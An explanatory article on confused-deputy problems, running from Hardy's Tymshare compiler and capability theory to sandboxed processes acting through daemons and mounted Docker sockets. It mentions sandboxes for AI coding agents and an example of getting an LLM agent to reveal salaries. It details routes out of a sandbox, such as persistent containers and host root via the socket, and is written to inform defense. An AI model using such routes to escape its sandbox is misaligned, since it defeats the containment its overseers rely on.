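# Confused deputies: how sandboxed processes act through services outside the sandbox

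## What a sandbox passes on to child processes, and what it cannot reach

A sandbox is a set of restrictions that an operating system enforces on a running program and on every further program it starts. People use sandboxes to run software they don't fully trust, such as a downloaded app or commands written by an AI coding agent. A deputy is a program that uses its own authority to act on another program's requests. It becomes a confused deputy when it uses that authority for a requester that has no right to it, a problem Norm Hardy named in a 1988 paper about a compiler. This problem arises whenever a sandboxed program can send messages to a deputy outside the sandbox. The sandbox stops the program from doing something itself, but the program gets the deputy to do it, even though the operating system enforces all its rules correctly.

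A sandbox's restrictions apply to a process, which is one run of a program, together with its memory and the operating system's record of what it may do. To use the disk or the network, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the request against the process's record before carrying it out. Without a sandbox, the record usually lets the process do everything the user may do. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates this with a game of Solitaire. The game needs only a window, the user's clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game, but the desktop systems of the time also allowed it to search the user's email and sell what it found.

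### What a child process inherits

When one process creates another, the new one is its child process. On Linux the parent typically has the kernel make a copy of it, and the copy then loads a different program. The kernel copies the restrictions too, and they stay in force when the new program loads, because they belong to the process and not to the program file. Landlock, a Linux feature with which any process can sandbox itself, works this way. According to the Linux kernel documentation, every new thread inherits its parent's Landlock restrictions, much as it inherits those of seccomp, a filter on system calls. (A thread is a strand of execution, and Linux can use the same system call to create threads and processes.)

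A child can add restrictions of its own but cannot drop the inherited ones. Each new set of rules becomes a layer on top of the inherited layers, and the kernel allows an action only if at least one rule in every layer allows it (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock LSM*). Suppose a process may write files 1 and 2, and its child adds a layer that allows writing to files 2 and 3. The child can then write only file 2, because that is the only file both layers allow. The rules therefore never let a child write a file that its parent may not write. The same holds for each later generation, so starting more processes does not add to the files the rules let a sandboxed program write.

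On Unix systems, a child process can gain rights that its parent lacked by loading a program file marked setuid. The mark makes the process run with the rights of the file's owner, who is often the administrator. Systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, has a setting called NoNewPrivileges that prevents this for a service and all its children. The setting is off by default, according to the systemd manual page that Arch Linux publishes.

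Resource limits are easier to evade. According to the same manual page, most of them, including the limit on processor time, apply to each process separately, so a process can get a fresh allowance by creating a child. Systemd has other limits that cover a whole service.

### A request creates no child

A daemon is a program that runs in the background and carries out requests from other programs. For example, one daemon manages the printer and another runs jobs at set times. Many daemons start when the machine boots, before the user opens anything. Programs can reach a daemon through a socket, an endpoint through which processes exchange messages. A Unix socket connects processes on the same machine and often appears as a file, so a program can connect to it using its path.

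Suppose a sandboxed program connects to such a socket and asks the daemon to write some text to a certain file. The daemon applies whatever rules its programmer gave it, then makes a system call to write the file. The kernel checks that call against the daemon's record, because the daemon made the call. The daemon inherited that record from its own parent when it started. The sandboxed program has not created a process, so the kernel never copied its restrictions to one. If the daemon starts a helper to write the file, the helper is the daemon's child and inherits from the daemon.

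Manuals for real systems mention this gap, usually in a caveat. The NoNewPrivileges setting applies to a service's own processes and any they create, directly or indirectly. According to the Arch Linux manual page, it does not affect processes that other services start at the request of those processes, such as through "at" or "crontab", two tools for scheduling commands. A scheduled command may run even after the user has shut down the sandbox and every process in it.

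Windows has a similar gap. A Windows job object groups processes so that limits can apply to the group. According to Microsoft's *Job Objects*, child processes created with CreateProcess join their parent's job by default, but those created with Win32_Process.Create do not. Win32_Process.Create sends a request to the Windows management service, which creates the process. Microsoft still describes the new process as a child of the requester.

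Making restrictions follow messages would be much harder than copying them when a process is created. The kernel handles a message mostly as a string of bytes, but it would have to work out which message led to each of the daemon's later actions. A daemon may serve twenty programs from one process, keep a queue and postpone some of the work until night.

A sandbox's restrictions do carry over in one case, when a process sends an open file through a Unix socket instead of sending the file's name. Salaün explains that Landlock fixes the rights over an open file when it is opened, and the kernel enforces them whichever process holds it. For example, if a sandboxed program may write to a file but not truncate it (cut it short), an unsandboxed daemon that receives the open file cannot use it to truncate the file either. Salaün gives the confused deputy as a reason for this design. If the program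 sends only the file's name, however, the daemon opens the file with its own rights, and the sandbox's restrictions don't apply.

A cruder remedy is to block the connection. Landlock has an access right that lets a sandbox block connections to Unix sockets that have a path and belong to processes outside it. Connections within the sandbox are always allowed. This right is recent. An earlier edition of the Linux kernel documentation lists controls for network ports and for "abstract" Unix sockets, which have no path, but none for sockets with a path. Once the sandbox allows a connection, Landlock does not control what the daemon does with the messages it receives.

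### Permission and authority

A list of what a sandboxed process may do therefore does not cover everything it can cause. The literature on object-capability systems, in which a program can reach an object only through an unforgeable reference to it, uses the terms "permission" and "authority" for this distinction. Miller and Shapiro define permission as the actions a program may perform on objects it can access directly, and authority as the effects it may cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

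Miller's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), gives an example in which Alice and Bob are programs. Alice has permission to write the system's password file. Bob does not, but he has permission to talk to Alice, and she writes any text he requests into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write the password file. That authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behaviour. If Alice began refusing some of Bob's requests, he would lose authority even though no permissions had changed.

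Even the same researchers do not always use these terms consistently. *Capability Myths Demolished*, another 2003 paper, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, uses "authority" for any ability to access a resource, whether direct or indirect. Miller's dissertation defines the terms informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited*, by Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), proposes formal definitions based on a small object-oriented calculus. Ordinary sets are enough to describe a handful of files and one daemon.

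Take five files, numbered 1 to 5. A sandboxed process, the caller, may write files 1 and 2. A daemon outside the sandbox may write all five, and its programmer has set it to write files 2, 3 and 4 for any process that asks. The caller can connect to the daemon's socket. Its permission is {1, 2}. Its authority is what it may write itself together with what the daemon will write for it:

{1, 2} ∪ {2, 3, 4} = {1, 2, 3, 4}

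File 5 is out of reach only because the daemon does not write it for others. A child that inherits both the caller's restrictions and access to the daemon has the same permission and authority as the caller.

Now suppose the caller wants to give its child less than it has itself. The results are a little odd.

| Process | Permission | Can it reach the daemon? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | {1, 2} | yes | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
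| Child with the same restrictions | {1, 2} | yes | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| Child that may write only file 1 | {1} | yes | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| Child that may write no file | none | yes | {2, 3, 4} |
| Child without access to the socket | {1, 2} | no | {1, 2} |

Removing the child's permission to write file 2 has no effect, because the daemon will still write the file for it. A child with no permission to write files still has authority over three, more than the caller itself is permitted to write. In this example, access to the socket matters more than the file rules. An administrator who reads only the file rules would rank the last child in the table among the most powerful, although it has the least authority of the five.

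Working out the caller's authority exactly requires knowing how the daemon behaves, which is generally the hard part, so Miller compares several ways of estimating that authority. Current permissions are trivial to read off and give {1, 2} here, but Miller classes this estimate as unsafe because it misses every indirect route. A second method follows the connections and assumes that any program along the way might do anything it has permission to do, which gives all five files. This method is easy and safe but too pessimistic, because an administrator who wanted to protect only file 5 would have to ban a daemon that never writes file 5 for anyone. Miller favours a bound that takes some of the programs' behaviour into account, which gives {1, 2, 3, 4} in the example. An administrator using this bound would never approve a policy that should be rejected, and would reject fewer good policies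 than with the second method.

This bound holds only if the facts about the daemon are correct. If a bug lets an unusual request through to file 5, the sandboxed process can again reach all five files, and an attacker inside the sandbox has good reason to look for such a bug. Relying on the daemon's behaviour seems reasonable when the daemon is small and accepts a short list of requests, but the pessimistic estimate may be more accurate for a large daemon that accepts free-form instructions.

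The distinction between permission and authority also complicates the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program should run with only the privileges its job requires. Miller finds it unclear whether "privilege" there should mean permission or authority. If the caller's job needs only files 1 and 2, its permission matches the job exactly, but its authority is twice as large as it should be.

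Reclassifying the daemon as part of the platform does not change the caller's authority either. The caller can cause changes to files 1, 2, 3 and 4 under both descriptions. The reclassification only makes having the daemon write file 3 one of the caller's permissions, because permission, in Miller's account, depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

### Lampson's rules for confined programs

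*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) had described the problem of indirect routes thirty years earlier, in the context of secrecy. A customer gives data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else, and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the service's owner. Lampson noted that the service could write a file in the owner's directory, send a message to a process the owner controls, or hide the data in the bill for its work. His rules for preventing such leaks also apply to actions, such as changing a file or placing an order, if one replaces "leak the data" with "do what the sandbox forbids".

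The strictest rule is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson counted any transfer of control that the confined program causes as a call, so the rule would also forbid sending a message that triggers a daemon. This is enough to prevent leaks if the program also keeps no memory between runs. But he found it quite impractical because it forbids calls to the kernel (which he called the supervisor), and without those a program cannot even read a file.

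He also could not simply exempt kernel calls that look harmless. Some systems refuse to let one program read a file while another has it open for writing. The service can therefore send one bit at a time by opening or closing a file, while an outside program tries to open the same file and notes whether it succeeds. The service can also make the machine busier or idler and let an outside program time the difference, even through the kernel's routine handling of memory and processor time. These signals matter less for actions, because they can cause a write to file 3 only if an outside program is watching for them and ready to act. Miller leaves these covert channels out of his analysis and considers only overt routes.

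Miller and colleagues describe a milder form of isolation that object-capability systems can enforce, in which programs within a group may call one another freely but have no connection leading out of the group. In the five-file example, the child without the socket is isolated in this way.

Lampson treated confinement as a constraint on a program while it runs, so the same program can run confined for one customer and unconfined for another. A confined program can therefore safely call other programs if they run confined too. The kernel cannot run confined, so Lampson made an exception for programs that the customer trusts. Under the resulting rule, transitivity, a confined program may call only trusted or confined programs.

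A child process is confined automatically because it inherits the limits of the sandboxed process that started it. A daemon that is already running does not inherit those limits, and confining it by hand is awkward. If an administrator limits the whole daemon to files 1 and 2, every other program that relies on it for files 3 and 4 stops working. Starting a separate copy of the daemon inside the sandbox is more promising. The copy is programmed to write files 2, 3 and 4 on request, but it inherits the sandbox's limit of files 1 and 2, so it can write only file 2. The caller gets some service and no extra authority. This works only if the daemon can do something useful with so few rights, and many daemons exist because they hold rights that their callers lack.

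That leaves trust, which means more here than in everyday use. Lampson calls a program trusted if the customer believes that it will not leak the data itself and will not help a confined program that calls it leak the data. The daemon in the example may be well written, come from a reputable company and do exactly what its manual describes, but it still fails the second condition because it helps any caller write files 3 and 4. Even when the customer believes that a daemon meets both conditions, that belief may be mistaken, and then the rule gives no protection.

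For actions, the test can use sets. Let S be the files that the sandbox is meant to allow, and D the files that the daemon will write on request, including any it causes other daemons to write. The daemon is safe to call if D ⊆ S. The kernel passes this kind of test because it checks each caller's own record and does less for a more restricted process. A daemon that treats all callers alike has the same D for every caller. If D = {2, 3, 4}, the daemon fails the test for a caller with S = {1, 2}, because it will write files 3 and 4, but it would be safe for a caller whose sandbox allows files 1 to 4.

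## The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The daemon in the five-file example wrote files 3 and 4 for its callers because its programmer had set it up to. A deputy can also write a file for a caller when nobody meant it to, as happened in the case that gave the confused deputy its name. Norm Hardy describes the case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as a nearly true story with inessential details changed. It happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

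Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also set it to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. Ordinary users had no right to write in that directory, so the staff marked the compiler's program file with a "home files license". This let the compiler write files in its own directory no matter who ran it, much like the setuid mark on Unix.

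SYSX also held BILL, the file with the billing information. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing information. Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm.

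Let U be the files the user may write and H the files in SYSX. When the compiler asked to open a file f, the operating system checked only whether

f ∈ U ∪ H

The compiler needed to check f ∈ H for the statistics and, separately, f ∈ U for the debugging output. BILL was in H but not in U, so it passed the combined check but would have failed a separate check of f ∈ U.

### Why the obvious repairs fail

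Hardy considers several checks the compiler could make. It could refuse any file outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse files in SYSX, but the name "SYSX" did not exist when the programmers wrote the debugging code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want the output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever another appeared. Each check requires the compiler to guess from a file's name whether the user may write to it.

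Least privilege would have limited the damage without removing the confusion. The compiler needed to write only one file in SYSX, STAT, and a narrower licence covering that file alone would have kept BILL safe. But a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics, and Hardy reminds anyone trying to solve the problem that STAT needs protection too. The security researcher Alan Karp goes further in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list thread that Miller started in March 2026. He thinks least privilege solves other problems and has nothing to do with this one.

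The compiler could instead find out which files the user may write to and apply the same limits itself. Karp objects that a deputy often shouldn't know its requester's permissions. He says that knowing them can violate company policy or even laws such as HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

The debugging code was correct when it was new, so testing it more carefully then would not have helped either. It became wrong when the staff added the licence, although nobody had changed the code. To notice, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even then it is unclear what they should have done. Similarly, each new clause in the operating system's rules that allowed programs to open some category of file created holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote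 down the conditions for opening a file, he needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's colleagues added a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. It could ask for STAT under its licence and for the debugging file under the user's rights. The operating system would then check BILL against U alone and refuse. This solved the compiler's problem, but some of Tymshare's other programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had kinds of authority that did not concern files. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the call, and it required changes across the system.

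### Ambient authority and capabilities

Hardy attributes the error to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. Users gave it their own rights by running it, and the licence added rights over SYSX. Its programmers intended it to use the licence for statistics and the user's rights for debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler could not specify which right to use.

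Miller and colleagues call this kind of authority ambient because a program exercises it without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name without choosing a credential, and the request simply succeeds or fails.

Hardy proposes using capabilities instead. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and grants access to it. Linux also uses the word for a fixed set of privilege flags, one of which lets a process change the owner of any file. In Hardy's proposal, the compiler would hold a capability to STAT and use it whenever it wrote statistics. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability to the file that should receive it. The compiler would write to whatever that capability referred to,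 without needing a file name or checking anything. A user without a capability to BILL could not make the compiler write there, even if they knew the file's name. The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) quotes Hardy's summary of the principle as "don't separate designation from authority", where designation means indicating which object one wants.

Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of a capability system's storage. He reports that such systems were usually smaller than comparable ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms. Hardy worked for Key Logic, which built the capability system KeyKOS, so this is a vendor's account. He also warns that in some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms, the combined disadvantages outweighed the benefits.

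Even so, ordinary Unix can imitate the solution for a single program. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe a version with a separate launcher. This version relies on file descriptors, the numbers a process uses to refer to its open files. A process must open a file itself, inherit the descriptor from its parent or receive it from another process, for example through a Unix socket, so it cannot gain access to a new file by guessing a number.

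The launcher has few rights beyond the user's and opens the debugging file itself. If the user names BILL, the kernel checks the launcher's rights and refuses to open the file, so the compiler is never involved. If the user names a file they are allowed to write to, the launcher passes the open file to the compiler, which writes its debugging output there. As with Landlock, the outcome depends on whether a process passes on an open file or only its name.

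The launcher protects only the files the compiler receives already open. A compiler also reads source files, which often refer to other files by name. Matt Rice, another participant in Miller's thread, calls compilers a "weird beast" for this reason. If the compiler still opens those files with its own ambient authority, a user may be able to confuse it through the source code instead. Rice suggests that the simplest compiler without this weakness would accept only file descriptors.

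### Testing a definition on the password program

Hardy explains the confused deputy through an example and never defines it formally. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, a single-author preprint, offers a definition. A privilege is a pair (o, r) of an operation and a resource, such as writing BILL, and Priv(p) is the set of privileges that p has. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

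1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U)
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)
3. U sends a request to D
4. as a consequence of the request, D executes (o, r)

Hardy's compiler meets all four conditions when it writes to BILL, but so does the Unix program that users run to change their passwords. The system keeps everyone's passwords, in scrambled form, in a file that ordinary users may not write. The password program is marked setuid, so it runs with the administrator's rights. When a user asks to change a password, the program checks who the user is and replaces that user's entry in the file. If Priv(U) lists the files that the user may write directly, every password change counts as a case of a confused deputy, even though the program does what its designers intended.

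Hardy's compiler fails the same test even in normal use. The user isn't allowed to write to STAT, but the compiler writes to it when the user runs the compiler. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines confused-deputy attacks on AI agents by a similar mismatch, in which the agent has access to a resource that the user lacks. Its example is an employee who gets an agent to show everyone's salaries. But a shop's agent that looks up a customer's order in a database that customers can't access would also meet the definition.

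The four conditions leave out whether the requester was entitled to have the action done. Gallo allows Priv to include actions that a user may cause without performing them directly, and later makes this explicit. The set C₀ contains everything the requester is entitled to cause. A deputy is confused when, because of a request, it performs an action outside C₀ on a target that the request designated. A payment service that moves a customer's money is not confused, even though the customer has no direct access to the banking system, because the customer was entitled to cause the payment. Writing the compiler's statistics also falls outside the definition, because Gallo treats it as the compiler's own housekeeping, which C₀ does not limit.

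The revised definition gives the right answer for the password program if the privileges are defined finely enough. "Write the password file" is too coarse, because no ordinary user is entitled to cause every change to that file. The user's C₀ should instead contain "replace my own entry". If a bug let the user replace someone else's entry, the action would be outside C₀ and the program would be a confused deputy. The file's permissions don't make this distinction, so someone has to decide what each user is entitled to cause and express it in terms the deputy can apply. Gallo assumes that a policy for translating between one program's privileges and another's already exists, and leaves building and checking it for later.

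Other definitions put the entitlement elsewhere. *Type-Confusion Security* (2026), which concerns typed programs, includes a minimum trust level for callers in each function's type and defines an attack as a call from a context below that level. A password function could accept calls from any user, while a function that rewrites the whole file would accept only the administrator's. Karp's definition is simpler: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Under this definition, the password program is not a confused deputy, because it chooses the file itself, but the compiler is one when the user names BILL. The payment service also seems to qualify, though, because it uses its own banking rights on an account that the customer named.

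Gallo's proposed remedy is to carry C₀ along with the request. If Cᵢ is the authority available at step i of the work, each step may keep or reduce the authority it receives but never add to it:

Cₙ ⊆ … ⊆ C₁ ⊆ C₀

A privilege missing at the start therefore cannot appear later, and the proof takes a few lines. Applying the rule is harder, because the system must know which actions a request caused. The compiler may write STAT on its own behalf, and a manipulated compiler might treat writing the debugging output the same way. Gallo acknowledges this limit and leaves the problem to whatever mechanism enforces the rule.

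### What capabilities can and cannot prevent

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) describes a small programming language for studying the problem. Each memory location, which can stand for a file, has an owner. Each piece of code runs with the rights of a principal, such as a user or a component. The principals form a hierarchy, and code may write to a location only if the code's principal ranks at or above the location's owner.

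The language has two alternative sets of rules. Under access control, the system checks the code's rights each time it writes to a location. Under capabilities, the system prevents code from ever obtaining a write reference that it isn't entitled to use. Neither set of rules lets code write to a location that its own principal may not write to, but access control allows every step that the capability rules allow and some that they forbid. Suppose a program may write to location 1 but not location 2, and tries to store a reference to location 2 in location 1. Access control allows this and would stop the program only if it later tried to write through the reference, while the capability rules stop it from storing the reference at all.

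Miller and colleagues had argued informally in 2003 that the two approaches differ in this way. They wrote that in most capability systems a program cannot designate a resource without also having authority over it, and that no system based on access lists can have this property. Rajani and colleagues present their result as a formal justification of that argument. Their result relies on a capability system that has an explicit access policy and inspects every value a program computes, which they admit takes a lot of computation. They regard this system as an idealised version of systems such as the security membrane in the Firefox browser.

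Their definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks looks at what an attacker can achieve. The attacker supplies code that runs alongside the deputy, and there is a set of locations that the attacker would like to change. The program is free from attack if, for each of these locations, at least one of the following holds when it finishes:

- the final value is the same whatever code the attacker supplies
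- the attacker's code could have written that final value there directly

In the first case the attacker has no influence over the location, and in the second the attacker doesn't need a deputy. Neither case applies to Hardy's compiler when a user names BILL, because the file's contents depend on the user's program and the user can't write to the file directly.

Access control does not stop this attack, because the attacker may hold a reference to BILL without being allowed to use it. The attacker passes the reference to the compiler, which uses it with its own rights. Under the capability rules, the attacker cannot obtain the reference. Rajani and colleagues also describe three attacks in which the deputy already has the reference it needs. In the simplest, the deputy copies a value to a protected location from one the attacker can write to. The attacker controls what the deputy writes but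 not where. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker corrupts a database through text sent to a web server. In the second attack, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a yes-or-no value that the attacker sets. In the third, a reference to a protected location is already in memory when the program starts, and the deputy uses it to write the attacker's value there.

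They also examine two alternatives to capabilities, both of which track where values come from. The system labels each value by the owners of the locations that contributed to it, and refuses to write a value with a low-ranking source to a high-ranking location. The simpler version tracks only data, while the fuller one also tracks decisions, so a write that depends on an attacker's yes-or-no value counts as influenced by the attacker. The table shows which rules stop each attack.

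| What the attacker controls | Access control | Capabilities | Tracking data | Tracking data and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which location the deputy writes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The value it writes | no | no | yes | yes |
| A decision about what it writes | no | no | no | yes |
| The value written through a stored reference | no | no | yes | yes |

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities do prevent every attack if neither the deputy's code nor the initial memory contains references to protected locations that the attacker wants to change. They call these restrictions extremely strong. The compiler in Hardy's solution does not meet them, because it holds a capability to STAT, a protected file. A deputy that met them could never write to anything its caller might want to misuse, so there would be little reason to have one.

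Full tracking needs neither condition, and they prove that it prevents every attack their language can express. However, it has more runtime overhead and stops some harmless programs. One of their examples has no attacker, but the rules halt it because a decision based on a low-ranking location affects a high-ranking one.

Their first definition is also too strict for the password program, since the user chooses what goes into a file that the user may not write. The same problem arises in their version of the compiler story, where the compiler is supposed to write the billing file and users affect the bill by submitting longer or shorter programs. They therefore let a programmer mark code as "endorsed", meaning that it acts on another's behalf on purpose, and the definition then exempts all of that code, whatever it does. An endorsed password program would count as free from attack even if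 a bug let any user change any password. Gallo's revised definition would catch the bug, but only if someone has written down the entitlements.

Rajani and colleagues present their findings as a correction to the 2003 paper, which they read as suggesting that confused-deputy attacks are impossible when nobody can designate a resource without having authority over it. One of the paper's diagrams and parts of its conclusion do give that impression, but its argument is more careful. Miller and colleagues write that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs, and that removing ambient authority helps but guarantees nothing. A program that holds separate keys can still be confused if it tries each one until one works. They call an attack impossible only when it depends on a malicious party designating a resource that it should not access. The 2016 results support this narrower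 claim. In the formal language, even access control requires code to present a reference before writing, yet access control does not stop the attack on BILL, which suggests that explicit references are not enough. The attacker must also be unable to pass on a reference it has no right to use.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about the term. An attacker who controls only the value has confused the deputy by the 2016 definition, but not by Karp's, because the deputy chose the resource. The difference still matters to someone who repairs a deputy by replacing file names with capabilities. After Hardy's repair, no user can direct the compiler's output to BILL, but a user could still distort the statistics in STAT by compiling thousands of odd programs. To prevent that, the compiler would need a rule about which counts to accept.

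In October 2026 Gallo returned to the 2016 attacks in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, another preprint, and treated all of them as chains of causes leading from a request to an action. When an action has several causes, it may use only the authority that all of them share:

C(action) ⊆ C(cause 1) ∩ C(cause 2) ∩ …

If a write to STAT depends on both the user's program and the compiler's own licence, the intersection of their rights excludes STAT because the user's side has no right to it. The compiler could then record its statistics only under an explicit exception. Gallo allows such exceptions if the system represents them as authorised, but his theorem does not cover what happens through them. The theorem also assumes that the system records every relevant cause and checks every protected action before accepting it.

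## The Docker socket inside a container

Docker is software for running programs in containers, a kind of sandbox that is common on servers. A daemon creates and manages the containers. A program that can send requests to this daemon can usually take control of the whole machine, even if it runs in a container that otherwise gives it access to almost nothing.

### What a container isolates and what the daemon does

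A container is a group of processes that the kernel separates from the rest of the machine, known as the host. According to Docker's security documentation, two kernel features provide most of this separation. Namespaces control what the processes can see. Each container has its own list of processes and its own network connections, so a program inside it can't see the processes of the host or of other containers. Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container uses. They prevent one container from using up the machine's resources, but they don't protect anyone's data.

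Docker also takes away most of the powers of root, the administrator account on Unix. A program running as root inside a container can't, for example, load new code into the kernel. Child processes inherit all these limits.

The Docker daemon runs outside the containers. It creates, stops and inspects them, and downloads and builds images, the packages of files from which containers start. The "docker" command only sends requests to the daemon, usually through a Unix socket. The daemon normally runs as root because creating a container involves mounting file systems and configuring networks, which Linux traditionally reserved for root.

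Programs inside containers often need the daemon too. A build system may run each job in a container, and a job may have to build an image or start a temporary database for its tests. A monitoring tool needs a list of the host's containers, with their logs and memory use. The quickest solution in both cases is to add one line of configuration that mounts the host's socket in the container, so that the socket file appears there.

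### One request, step by step

Suppose a build job runs in a container with 2 GB of memory and access to a single project directory. Someone has also mounted the Docker socket in it. The job needs a second container, so the following happens:

1. The job connects to the socket and sends a request that names an image, a command to run, the host directories to share, a memory limit and any extra privileges.
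2. The daemon checks that the request makes sense. By default it doesn't check whether this particular caller should have what it asks for.
3. The daemon has a helper program create a process with new namespaces and a new control group, set up as the request describes.
4. The daemon sends the job an identifier for the new container.

The new container's restrictions come from the request. If P(x) is the set of things that x may do itself, then for an ordinary child process

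P(child) ⊆ P(parent)

while for a container created through the socket

P(new container) ⊆ P(daemon)

The build job does not appear in the second line at all. Since the daemon is root, the second line also excludes very little.

| | Child process of the build job | Container that the job requests |
|---|---|---|
| Host files it can reach | the project directory at most | any directories the request names |
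| Memory | counts towards the job's 2 GB | has its own limit, or none if the request sets none |
| Created by | the job | the daemon's helper |
| When the job's container stops | the kernel ends it | it keeps running |

The last row follows from the one above it. When someone stops the build container, the kernel ends every process in that container's process namespace. The new container has its own namespace and does not descend from the job, so it keeps running. A request can also configure the daemon to restart the new container whenever it exits or the machine reboots.

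Most leftover containers are accidents, such as a test database that keeps running after a build crashes. But a malicious job can deliberately leave a program running in another container after the build system deletes the job's own. To end that program, an administrator has to notice the extra container, work out where it came from and tell the daemon to stop it.

### Read-only sockets and root access

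Mounting the socket read-only does not limit a monitoring tool to viewing containers, though some administrators do it for that purpose. A read-only mount stops programs from changing the files on it, but Linux still lets them connect to a socket and send messages, because doing so changes no file. The kernel also doesn't distinguish a request to list containers from a request to delete one.

Access to the socket amounts to root access because Docker ordinarily lets a caller share any host directory with a new container, including the top-level directory that contains all the others. Docker does not limit what the container may do there, so a program in it can change any file on the host, including those that control who may log in as root. Docker therefore warns that only trusted users should control the daemon. None of this requires breaking out of the build container, whose own restrictions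 stay in force.

Docker Desktop, the version for Windows, Mac and Linux desktops, runs the daemon in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own kernel. In a 2024 advisory, Docker describes the privileges an attacker could gain there as limited to the VM. But Docker Desktop can also share the user's files with the VM, and an attacker may care more about those files than about root access.

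### Is this daemon confused?

Like Hardy's compiler, the Docker daemon uses its own authority for callers who have much less. But Docker's *Access authorization plugin* describes the default rule as "all or nothing", meaning that anyone who can connect may run any command. Under that rule, every caller who can connect is entitled to do so, and the daemon can't wrongly accept one. If anyone made a mistake, it was the person who mounted the socket in the build container.

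The definitions from the previous section lead to different answers here. Under Karp's definition, the daemon is a confused deputy whenever a caller names a host directory, because it uses its own permissions on something another program designated. The 2016 definition gives the same answer, since the caller changes files that it couldn't write directly. Under Gallo's revised definition, the answer depends on which rules determine what the caller is entitled to cause. If the daemon's rule applies, the caller is entitled to everything, so the daemon isn't a confused deputy. If the build container's restrictions apply, the caller is entitled to only one project directory, and the daemon exceeds that entitlement as soon as it shares any other directory.

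The daemon has the information it would need to apply the stricter rule. It created the build container and keeps a record of its settings, and it can get the ID of the process at the other end of a Unix socket from the kernel. By default, it doesn't use that ID to look up the container's settings.

It seems clearer to keep the term "confused deputy" for a program that should distinguish between requesters and fails to, because an open service needs a different fix. A programmer can fix a confused deputy by correcting or adding the check that is wrong or missing for some requests. An open service is working as designed, so someone must either write a policy for it or keep untrusted programs from connecting.

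An open service can also let other programs do much more damage when they act as confused deputies. Docker gives the example of a web server that creates containers for its users through the daemon. If the server passes on a user's parameters without checking them carefully, a malicious user can have the daemon create arbitrary containers. The web server is the confused deputy because it is allowed to create containers and the user is not.

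Before version 0.5.2, the Docker daemon accepted requests on a network port that only programs on the same machine could reach. Those programs included browsers, so a malicious website could act through the daemon too, by making a visitor's browser send it a request. Docker replaced the port with a Unix socket, which also let administrators use file permissions to control who could connect.

### Withholding the socket

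The simplest fix is not to mount the socket. Programs that used it then lose some functions or need another way to provide them. A monitoring tool can still read resource use from the kernel, but it loses the daemon's information about each container. A build system needs a tool that can build images without the host's daemon.

Removing the socket file is enough only if the container has no other route to the daemon. In August 2025, Docker fixed a flaw in Docker Desktop, listed publicly as CVE-2025-9074. According to Docker's security announcements, a malicious container could reach the daemon and start more containers even without the socket mounted, which could expose the user's files. The route was Docker's internal network, according to *Docker Desktop allows unauthenticated access to Docker Engine API from containers* (2025), a vulnerability database record from GCVE. The flaw affected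 versions from 4.25 up to, but not including, 4.44.3.

Two security-related settings made no difference. Containers could reach the daemon whether or not the user had turned on the option to open it to unencrypted network connections from their own machine. Enhanced Container Isolation, which puts stronger restrictions on containers, didn't help because the attacking container didn't need to break any restriction. It only had to send a request, which the daemon carried out. In some setups, such as Docker Desktop for Windows with one common configuration, such a request could make the daemon share the host's drive with the rights of the user who ran Docker Desktop.

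GCVE classes the flaw as "Exposure of Resource to Wrong Sphere", which fits an open service better than a confused deputy. Blocking one route to a service doesn't control access to it if another route is open. If the daemon had required proof of identity on every connection, it would have refused a container that found the internal address. Docker's security documentation now requires callers connecting over HTTP to present certificates. It also warns that containers may reach the daemon's network address even when a firewall blocks other machines.

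GCVE also lists the flaw as exploited, though only on the evidence of one threat-intelligence feed with a stated confidence of 70 per cent.

### Filtering the requests

A second fix is to put a filter between the container and the daemon. In one version, the container connects to a small proxy, which has access to the real Docker socket and forwards only the requests its rules allow. The proxy is now the deputy, and the container's authority depends on those rules.

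Simple rules can work for monitoring. The proxy can allow requests to list containers and read their statistics while refusing any request that creates or changes something. Read access still has risks, since a container's settings may include passwords set as environment variables.

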